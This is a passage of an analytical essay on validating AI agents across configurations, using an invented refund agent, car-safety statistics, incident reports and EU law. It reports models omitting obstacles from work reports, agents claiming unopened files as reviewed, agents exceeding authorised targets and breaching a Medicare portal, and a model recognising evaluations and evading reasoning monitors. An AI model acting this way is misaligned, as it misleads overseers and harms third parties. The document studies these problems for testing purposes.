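Two cases from November 2026 show the same problem outside research papers. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

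If the nonprofit is right, the result carried over from one configuration to the other, and any missing safeguards made little difference. The figure may misrepresent Claude's website if Anthropic is right, but it is still useful to integrators, who connect their products through the developer interface. Web search could account for part of any difference between the two. Anthropic's update on election safeguards says that Claude can find current information when web search is enabled. It also says that Anthropic used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether Claude started a search. An integrator who leaves search off gets answers from training data that stops at a fixed date.

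Someone could easily settle the dispute by putting the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, with search on and off, and publishing the counts. "Comparable" is too vague without the counts. If each test had 100 questions and Claude got 33 wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 43 percent, a range wide enough that the safeguards could still help quite a lot.

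The other case concerns unreported obstacles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention things that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card's summary, as relayed by Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the models as more likely "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

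Both statements can be true because one is about the model alone and the other is about the model inside Codex. A company that connects GPT-6.2 Astra to its own software does not get Codex's instructions. If a payment failed, for example, the hypothetical refund agent might close the email without telling anyone. The retailer could write an instruction against this, but it would have to test the instruction on its own agent, since Gupta and colleagues' reminder greatly changed one model's behavior and barely affected another's.

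Evidence that a model has a problem may carry over to an agent built on it better than evidence that it doesn't. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. Letting agents delegate work to subagents increased the number of files they covered but did not fix the misleading reports. If a provider finds a problem in one configuration, an integrator has good reason to look for it in another, but a provider's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that other configurations are free of it.

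### Naming the configuration

A test result therefore needs a description of what the tester ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The quoted phrase shows that the 48 percent figure does not describe Sol as sold. The sentence does not make clear whether Astra's safeguards were also off, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model rather than from safeguards.

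Providers can get their own configurations wrong, too. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

Yang and colleagues, who measured how often agents block unauthorised actions, reported on 17 combinations of model and harness, and that is a better unit than the model alone. The specimen record for the refund agent already gives the model version, instructions and tools. The experiments above suggest adding:

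- the exact names and descriptions of the tools, as the model sees them
- the harness and its version, including how it splits tasks or shortens their history
- the interface, the effort setting, and which safeguards and searches were on
- the format of the test questions and the method of scoring

This would add perhaps a page to the record. Most of the information is already in the tester's files, since the tests could not have run without it.

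*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases in older industries could rely on a well-specified system boundary and a stable design. But a generative model's behaviour changes with its prompts, and its risks change with the scaffolding around it.

### Choosing among 1,024 configurations

If every configuration could behave differently, an integrator might have to test a great many of them. Suppose the invented retailer keeps the model version fixed and considers four options for each of five settings: the wording of the instructions, the set of tools, the safeguards, how far back the agent's memory goes, and the effort setting. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 configurations. Testing each one on 1,000 emails would take 1,024,000 runs.

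Running the model may cost relatively little. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about 120 dollars for 17,496 planned runs, or about 0.7 cents each. At that price, a million runs would cost around 7,000 dollars, though a stronger model reading long threads could cost ten times as much. Judging the results is harder. Staff could decide the right action for each of the 1,000 emails once, and software could then check the agent's action in every configuration. But someone would also have to read the million replies, which would take about 17,000 hours at a minute each.

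Software testers often use pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values at least once instead of every combination. Sixteen configurations are enough for that here, and each cell in this table is one of them, with its instructions, tools and safeguards.

| Memory | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A1w | B2x | C3y | D4z |
| One week | B3z | A4y | D1x | C2w |
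| One month | C4x | D3w | A2z | B1y |
| One year | D2y | C1z | B4w | A3x |

Any two values from different settings, such as instructions C and tools 1, occur together exactly once, in this case with a year's memory and medium effort. No smaller plan would work, because the instructions and tools alone have 16 combinations and each configuration can contain only one of them. The retailer would need 16,000 runs and about 270 hours of reading.

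The plan would catch a problem like the one Gringras found, where a particular model did badly with a particular scaffold. It may miss a problem that occurs only when three particular values are combined, because the 16 configurations include only a quarter of the possible triples. If one configuration does badly, the retailer can't tell from the table which of its ten pairs of values caused the problem, and would have to change one setting at a time to find out.

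After a change to an agent already in use, the retailer can ask which results the change affects.

| Change to the invented agent | Results that still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on refunds falls from 200 to 150 euros | Tests of the order-number filter | The payments tool around the new limit; emails about items costing 150 to 200 euros |
| Someone adds a sentence to the instructions | Tests of the payments tool and the filter | The agent's decisions and replies, for every kind of email |
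| Someone renames the payments tool | Tests of what the tool accepts and refuses | The agent's decisions and replies, for every kind of email |
| The agent gains a memory of past emails | Tests of the payments tool and the filter | All of the agent's decisions and replies, plus new tests with several emails from one customer |

An engineer who changes one part of ordinary software, such as the payments tool or the filter, can trace which other parts depend on it. She can't do this inside the model, which processes its instructions, the tool descriptions and the email together, so a new sentence about late parcels could alter how it handles broken lamps. The more the retailer enforces in ordinary software, the more of its evidence still holds after a change of wording.

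Even so, the retailer will want a quick check before repeating 6,000 tests over one sentence. A random sample of 300 emails would be too small. At the specimen record's failure rate of 21 in 6,000, it would contain about one failure, and nobody would notice if the rate had doubled. In the same record, the agent picked the wrong order in 45 of 300 emails about two orders. A rise from 45 to 75 on those emails would stand out. The retailer could keep such a set of hard emails as a quick check and run the full tests whenever the score rises or falls. A steady score would be some comfort, but the new sentence might still have harmed the agent's handling of simple emails.

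### Results that would settle the question

Providers could answer much of this by publishing results for the same tests in several configurations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running a model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If OpenAI repeated the comparison in two agents built by other companies, its customers would learn whether that ratio holds outside Codex.

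A stricter test would have a provider choose 20 customers' agents and predict the failure rate of each, using only its own tests and a description of the configuration. The customers would then measure the real rates. If the predictions were within a factor of two for 18 of the 20, the retailer could reasonably start from the provider's record and test only what is different about its own shop. If the provider ranked the agents correctly but got the rates wrong, its tests would be useful mainly for choosing a model.

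The tests would have to cover ordinary mistakes. Most of the safety experiments described here measured how models respond to harmful requests or benchmark questions. None measured how often an agent refunds the wrong coffee machine, so the retailer has no evidence about this until it tests the agent on its own emails.

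## Can the risk from unknown scenarios be measured?

When the retailer tests its agent on its own emails, it has to decide how many are enough and what a good result implies about emails nobody has thought of. Car makers face the same problem under SOTIF. Before release, they have to show that the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) is acceptable, including the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios.

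Khlaaf leaves likelihoods out of her method, Barrett and colleagues want suppliers to estimate them, and supporters of enforcement would rather cap the damage.

### How car makers set a test distance

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an ISO 21448 example of an automatic emergency brake. The hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which can cause the car behind to hit the braking car. The example requires the rate of needless braking to be no higher than the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

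Suppose drivers in one country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million kilometres. That rate becomes the limit for needless braking. To show with 95 percent confidence that the brake stays below the limit, engineers have to drive about three times the 2 million kilometres, or 6 million, without any needless braking.

The factor of three comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If a test is long enough to produce λ events on average, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ. For λ = 3 this is about 5 percent, so a car exactly at the limit would complete the test cleanly only one time in 20. For 95 percent confidence,

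test distance = −ln(0.05) / maximum acceptable rate ≈ 3 / maximum acceptable rate.

Most hazardous behaviour does no harm, and the standard lets engineers shorten the test to account for this. If only one needless braking in 20 would lead to a collision, the acceptable rate of needless braking is 20 times higher and the test distance falls to 300,000 kilometres. Engineers then need separate evidence for the one-in-20 figure.

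Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find three faults in the standard's version of this calculation. The calculation considers one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. It makes each probability depend only on the previous step in the chain. It also treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. In their example, a car that prefers motorways will follow more trucks, so it is more likely to encounter sheets of ice falling from a truck ahead.

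Their own formula adds up every known route to a harm:

P(harm) ≤ sum of P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given T and B) × P(H given T, B and E).

T is a triggering condition, B is the hazardous behaviour it sets off, E is an event that exposes somebody to the hazard, and H is the harm. The table applies the formula to two triggering conditions for the invented refund agent, before the retailer adds any filter. Here, exposure means the payments tool accepts the wrong request, and harm means the retailer doesn't get the money back.

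| Triggering condition | Emails a day | Agent acts wrongly | Tool pays | Money is lost | Losses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread quotes two order numbers | 10 | 15% | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Customer claims part of the price | 40 | 10% | 75% | 80% | 2.4 |

The two rows add up to three losses a day. The breakdown also reduces the testing needed, because the retailer can count two-order threads in years of old emails without running the model, and then test the model on only a few hundred of those threads. But the frequencies depend on the agent, as Putze and colleagues found for cars. If the agent ended each reply with "just answer this email if you need anything else", more customers would write under old threads and the losses in the first row would increase.

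The sum leaves out any triggering condition that nobody has identified, however much damage it does. Putze and colleagues explicitly assume that the harm occurs only through a combination on the list. The formula therefore measures only the risk from known scenarios. To include the unknown ones, the tester has to count bad outcomes whatever their cause, which is the purpose of the long test drive.

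Putze and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove a limit on harm from highly automated cars by mileage alone. Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways of reducing the amount of test driving needed, including simulation and staged tests, and conclude that none can fully replace the driving. The standard also permits a purely qualitative assessment of all these risks, so a company can follow it without publishing or even calculating a number.

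### What 271 million miles measure

Waymo has driven enough miles to attempt a direct measurement, though most of them were in commercial service. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95 percent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

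The factor of three shows how far the figures for single cities can be trusted. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crash in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the true rate there is probably below 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles. The human rate is 0.15, so the evidence clearly favours Waymo. The cars also had none in Atlanta, but drove only 8.6 million miles. The upper limit there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, and an average human driver would have had about a 15 percent chance of having no such crash over that distance.

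The comparison also needs care because police never hear of many human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this in the human figure for injuries but not in the one for serious injuries. An independent count is still consistent with Waymo's result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, counts 64 crashes serious enough for a police report over about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars.

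The mileage data also covers less than SOTIF does. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the page counts only crashes, so it omits cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. An earlier Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, examined only the outcomes that were frequent enough for statistical tests. A scenario that has not yet caused a crash may still be unnoticed.

### Three thousand emails without a mistake

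Suppose the retailer improves its agent and runs it on 3,000 old emails, chosen at random, with the payments tool disconnected. Staff find no wrong refunds. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. At 10,000 emails a day, the agent could still issue up to about 10 wrong refunds a day on average.

The next table gives the number of tests for stricter limits, and for plans that tolerate one or two failures.

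| Highest acceptable number of wrong refunds | Tests if none may fail | Tests if one may fail | Tests if two may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 a day | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 a month | 900,000 | 1.4 million | 1.9 million |

The bottom row needs at least 90 days' worth of emails, and somebody has to know the right answer to each one.

A longer test plan can be better than the shortest one because a good agent is more likely to pass it. An agent that makes mistakes at a third of the permitted rate would still make at least one in the 3,000 emails, and so fail, 63 percent of the time. With 6,300 emails and two mistakes allowed, the same agent would pass 65 percent of the time. The retailer must choose the plan before testing starts. Betschinske and colleagues point out that testers may not extend a failed test until the average looks acceptable, because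 this makes it easier for a bad system to pass. The testers have to modify the system and start again.

Starting again creates its own risk when changes are easy to make. Suppose an agent is exactly at the limit, and an engineer rewords an instruction after each failed test in a way that makes no difference. Each new test gives the agent a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so after ten attempts its chance of having passed at least once is about 40 percent. A car maker can hardly afford ten test programmes, but the retailer could run ten tests in a week, so its record should include the failed ones.

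### Failures seen only once

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the overall failure rate, but it doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses this second problem. It requires a log with every failure sorted by type.

Suppose the retailer has logged 400 failures, and 20 of them are of types that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 20/400, or 5 percent. This estimate treats a failure picked at random from the log as if it were the next one to arrive. That failure is of a new type only if none of the other 399 shares its type, which is true of 20 of the 400.

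In SOTIF's terms, this estimates what share of the agent's failures come from unknown hazardous scenarios, without anyone needing to describe them. If the agent takes 35 wrong actions a day, as in the specimen record, nearly two a day would be of a kind the retailer has never seen. The estimate is rough. If another ten types appeared exactly twice, the true share could be from about 2 to 8 percent.

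The estimate also depends on how staff sort the failures. If they log "wrong order" as one type, it may account for 90 entries. If they split it by product and language, some of the 90 may each become the only failure of their type, and the estimate rises even though the agent hasn't changed. The retailer should assign two failures to the same type if the same measure would prevent both.

The estimate gives every failure equal weight. The 5 percent might all be odd phrasings that cost the shop 20 euros each, or it might include a confirmation email that reveals a woman's new address to her husband.

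A log can also be a poor sample of the failures, because customers who receive too little complain, but someone who receives 180 euros for a 45-euro lamp may keep quiet. To correct for this, staff would have to check randomly chosen emails instead of waiting for complaints. At a rate of 35 failures in 10,000 emails, they would need to read about 114,000 emails to find 400 failures. At a minute each, that would take 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one employee's work.

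### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the test emails resemble the ones the agent will receive. A random sample of last year's emails represents last year's customers and products. A company with a new service has no old emails and may have to simulate them. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate customers and tool responses for an agent that helps customers of Nubank, a digital bank, with card delivery in Brazil.

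One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that Nubank had deployed. Automated graders looked for five kinds of failure, and the simulated and real scores were highly correlated. Four versions is a small sample, but the bank used the simulation for a less demanding purpose, choosing which versions to try on customers. In one live trial, a model chosen this way raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 8.82 percentage points.

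Choosing a version is easier than measuring a failure rate. If 250 simulated conversations produced no failures, that would only put the rate below 1.2 percent, and only for the kinds of customers the simulator can generate. The tools are also simulated, so the tests don't cover the bank's real systems. For the refund agent, the tests would miss a payment that fails because a card has expired.

A second difficulty is that the test cases may not be independent. Suppose the retailer's 3,000 emails come from 30 ordinary days. In a parcel strike, a single gap in the refund rules causes thousands of wrong decisions at once, so for this hazard the retailer has only 30 observations, one per day. Thirty days without a strike show only that strikes probably affect fewer than 10 percent of days, and more emails from the same month would not lower that figure.

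The failure rate must also stay constant. Waymo changed its software while it accumulated its mileage, so adding up the miles assumes that each new version is at least as safe as the last. Language models change less predictably, because a new version can fix one failure and introduce another. OpenAI's researchers found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although changes to the instructions may explain part of this.

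Past results don't predict future failure rates when adversaries are involved. The upper limit of 0.1 percent applies only to emails drawn from the same source as the test, and no number of honest emails can establish a limit on how often a fraudster will reuse a phrase that works.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a brake, a language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

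This could weaken a clean result considerably. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90 percent of the retailer's tests, perhaps because the disconnected payments tool always returns the same confirmation number, and is more careful in those. Only the other 300 emails are then evidence of how it behaves in service. The upper limit rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, which is 100 wrong refunds a day. The retailer would not know this had happened unless it looked for signs that the agent recognised the tests.

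One remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model showed signs of recognising an evaluation about as often in these tests as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

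### Forecasts for language models

The same OpenAI study is the best available check on whether anyone can predict a model's failure rate. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in real use, and reconstructed what the method would have predicted for earlier models.

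Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, the method was right in 92 percent of cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in 54 percent. These results are good evidence that the frequency of a learned model's failures can be measured.

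On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories and less accurate in the other nine. Many rates had barely changed, so a forecast could add little.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a superficial call to its search tool as if it were a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error of this size, a retailer that expected one wrong refund a day would get 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, including tools whose output depends on earlier events. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

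An integrator should be cautious about this result, because agents depend on tools more than ChatGPT does. The main comparison also excluded business accounts, the developer interface and Codex, which are how most integrators use a model. But the method would suit the retailer, which has its own emails to replay. It can also work without a provider's private data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on a public collection of chats and in real use.

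Replaying traffic can uncover failures that nobody had named. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated review of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But replay works best for common failures. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks, because a random sample of conversations is unlikely to contain them.

Other researchers try to forecast rare behaviour from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model would give a particular unwanted response to each test query, so they don't have to wait for a failure to occur. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate to more queries than they tested.

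Suppose the riskiest of 100 test emails has a one-in-a-million chance of making the refund agent disclose an address. For the riskiest of 1,000 emails, the chance is one in 100,000, and for the riskiest of 10,000, it is one in 10,000. If the trend continued, the riskiest of 10 million emails would have a one-in-ten chance, and the retailer receives that many in less than three years. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

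The method needs a named behaviour, here the disclosure of an address, but not a list of the emails that might cause it. It therefore covers unknown triggering conditions for a known hazard, but not hazards that nobody has named. Its forecasts still assume that future emails come from the same source as the test emails.

A forecast estimates how often a failure will occur but doesn't show what it would look like. For that, a tester needs realistic examples. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, generating replies until one fails takes about 100,000 attempts per example. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to produce such examples directly. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects real failures by generating replies until enough fail and then trains the model on them, so the rarest failures are still the hardest to study before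 release.

### How long discovery takes in use

Users may find problems that testers miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its pre-release tests had looked good, but that none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. Users found the problem quickly because it was common and millions of people could see it.

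OpenAI's record from 2026 is less reassuring. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the last four as critical, and that it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

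According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity because of a different incident, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. The evidence was in the company's own records for about eight weeks before anyone recognised what the agent had done, and OpenAI took almost four more weeks to notify the government.

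The review covered activity from training and evaluation, so the harm seems to have occurred before release, while OpenAI was still developing or testing a model. A test in which an agent can reach real systems exposes other people to the unknown scenarios that the test is supposed to find, so it needs the same monitoring as a product in service.

The retailer can calculate its own delay in finding a failure. Suppose a type of failure occurs in one email in 100,000, or once every ten days, and staff check a random 3 percent of the agent's emails. They will find it after about 11 months on average, when it has happened about 33 times. Checking 30 percent would cut the delay to about a month, at ten times the cost.

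Directing the checks at suspicious cases may take less work. OpenAI uses AI reviewers to search millions of conversations for problems, and found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of its rules for model behaviour. Looking for worsening moods would help the retailer find customers who did not get their money. It would miss the customer who was happy to receive 180 euros, so the retailer should also compare payments with its stock and order records.

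Developers can turn a known failure into a test. Before putting a long-running model back into internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. Its new monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In SOTIF's terms, this process moves scenarios from the unknown to the known, but the replay can't show how many remain unknown.

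Published incidents can't supply that number either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 19 cases, mainly from what companies have made public, and cannot rule out much more severe ones that the companies did not report or catch. Nobody has published the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so the 19 cases can't be turned into a rate. Companies also differ in what they disclose. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

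Incident reports often lack the details that would help others look for the same failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers share how an agent was trained and designed, and the circumstances in which it was working. With that information, an integrator could at least check whether its own configuration has the same weakness.

### Testing the forecasts themselves

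Companies could test these estimates by making them in advance and publishing the results. A dozen integrators with different agents could each check randomly chosen actions until it had logged 400 failures. Each would then settle its definitions of a failure and a failure type, and use them to predict the overall failure rate for the following six months and the share of the next 100 failures in that period that would be of new types. The six months should include at least one change of model version.

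If the retailer predicted that 5 of the next 100 failures would be new and found 4 or 8, the estimate would have been accurate enough to be useful. If it found 20, at least one assumption was wrong, and the dates of the new failures might show whether the cause was the new model, a strike or a fraudster. If predictions matched results for most of the agents, that would justify including a figure for unknown scenarios in a record of validated scope, with an expiry date.

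If errors like the 21-fold miss turned up in several of the agents, that would be a reason to leave such figures out. The retailer would do better to record how many emails it had tested and rely on a limit that holds whatever the failure rate, such as its daily cap on payments. Even a successful trial would not measure the rarest and most severe failures, since a dozen agents may not produce one in six months.

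## Who keeps the scope current, and who decides when provider and integrator disagree?

Every figure in the retailer's record, including any forecast of unknown failures, describes the agent and its customers at the time of the tests. A figure can go out of date when the provider changes the model, the retailer changes the agent or its purpose, or outside conditions change. Often only one company can see the change when it happens.

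### Three kinds of change

The provider's changes are the hardest for the retailer to see. Suppose the provider adjusts a safeguard and the model begins to refuse emails that mention batteries, but the version number stays at 7.2. The retailer finds out a week later, when customers who returned faulty torches ask about their missing refunds.

The retailer can keep track of its own changes if the employee who keeps the record hears about them. That employee may not learn that the marketing department has promised customers 60 days to return opened cosmetics, or that an engineer has given the agent a tool for issuing vouchers. The agent's purpose can also change without any engineering work. If it sorts complaints well, someone in human resources may start forwarding job applications to it. The provider might notice the voucher tool in the requests it receives, but it has no way of knowing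 about the new returns policy.

As an example of a change in the world, suppose customers start letting AI assistants write their complaints, and one popular assistant pastes the customer's whole order history into every email. Threads with several order numbers rise from 10 a day to 400. The retailer's filter still sends them all to staff, who spend three minutes on each, so the work grows from half an hour a day to 20 hours. The retailer would see this in its count of handovers. A provider that serves hundreds of shops might spot the pattern sooner, if its terms let it examine their traffic.

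### When someone else updates the model

Aircraft makers freeze their software after certification. Lee and colleagues point out in their January 2026 work on safety cases that the owner of a system built on another company's model can't count on doing the same, because the supplier may update the model outside the owner's control. They add that such models change "without notice", so users can't anticipate or verify how the risks shift.

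Their remedy is a safety case that people revise throughout the system's life. Developers link each claim to live measurements and gather new evidence for each version, and a registry keeps the validated versions so that auditors can trace what changed. The retailer could link the claim "fewer than 1 refund in 300 goes to the wrong order" to a weekly count from random checks. If the count exceeded the limit, the claim would be suspended until someone investigated.

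Integrators who buy a fixed version of a model have some protection against changes without notice. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI sold developers dated versions of their models, and also offered model names that switched to a newer version when one came out. Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Providers can revise such terms, so the retailer should check the ones in force when it signs. Even with a fixed version, the provider can change the safeguards around the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

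Sixty days' notice gives the retailer enough time, but not much more. If staff repeat all 6,000 tests and spend a minute reading each reply, they need 100 hours, or nearly three weeks of one employee's time. They could do two such rounds, with time in between to fix any problems they find in the first. A retailer that adopted a new version every ten weeks would go through this process five times a year.

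Running the old and new versions side by side saves much of that work. Software can compare their final actions on the same 6,000 emails, so staff need to judge only the emails where the actions differ. Suppose they differ on 30 emails, and the old version is right on 18 and the new one on 12. Failures then rise from 21 to 27, a difference small enough to be chance, and judging the 30 emails takes staff half an hour. They would still have to read a sample of the replies, because two versions can take the same action and explain it differently. The comparison is possible only while the provider offers both versions, so a guaranteed overlap may be more useful to an integrator than a longer notice period.

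### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act ties many duties to a system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. As in medical-device law, the system's provider defines this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the Act, a company that builds a finished AI system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The hypothetical retailer is therefore the provider of its refund agent, although another company is the provider of the model inside it.

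The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that handles lamp refunds is probably not high-risk. Under Article 25, a company other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

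Suppose a software company sells the refund agent to 500 shops, and one shop uses it to rank job applicants. That shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to manage its risks, document it and arrange human oversight. The software company no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still give the shop the necessary information and reasonable technical access. It doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the instructions can be enough.

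Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components about information, technical access and other help. Such an agreement could also cover notice of model updates. Article 25 doesn't require one for the refund agent, so the retailer has to negotiate notice as an ordinary customer.

A company that changes the model itself becomes a model provider under a different test. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose the retailer further trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 old emails of 500 tokens (short pieces of text) each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 3 × 10^19 operations. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations,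 the threshold is 10^25, more than 300,000 times the retailer's figure.

Few integrators will reach the threshold, and new instructions or tools don't count towards it because they involve no training. The threshold is also a poor guide to whether old test results still hold, since just renaming a tool can change how often an agent does something harmful.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

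### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Article 25 determines who is responsible after a change of purpose, but a provider and a customer may disagree about whether the customer should be allowed to make it. The clearest case so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department's work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

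On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from defence contracts and subcontracts. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Congress had Russian and Chinese suppliers in mind when it passed the broader of these laws in 2018.

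The two sides were arguing about whether the model is reliable enough for certain uses, and also about who may decide on those uses.

### Is the model reliable enough?

The reliability claim concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them (Amodei, 2026). He did not rule such weapons out for good, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

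In emails that became part of the court record, Amodei based the proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company that trained and tested a model is well informed about these. But in his public statement he gives no failure rate, names no particular weapon and sets no level of reliability that would be enough, so readers can't tell which military tasks fall outside the validated scope or what evidence would bring one within it.

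He objected to mass surveillance mostly for a different reason, which is that the law has not caught up with AI. He argued that the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that a model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Making the model more accurate would not fix this problem and might make it worse.

The department offered little evidence that the models were reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It said it did not intend to use Claude for such weapons or for surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. The lack of objections from other suppliers does not show that the models are reliable.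 The department had used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, but good results there are little evidence of how well it would choose targets.

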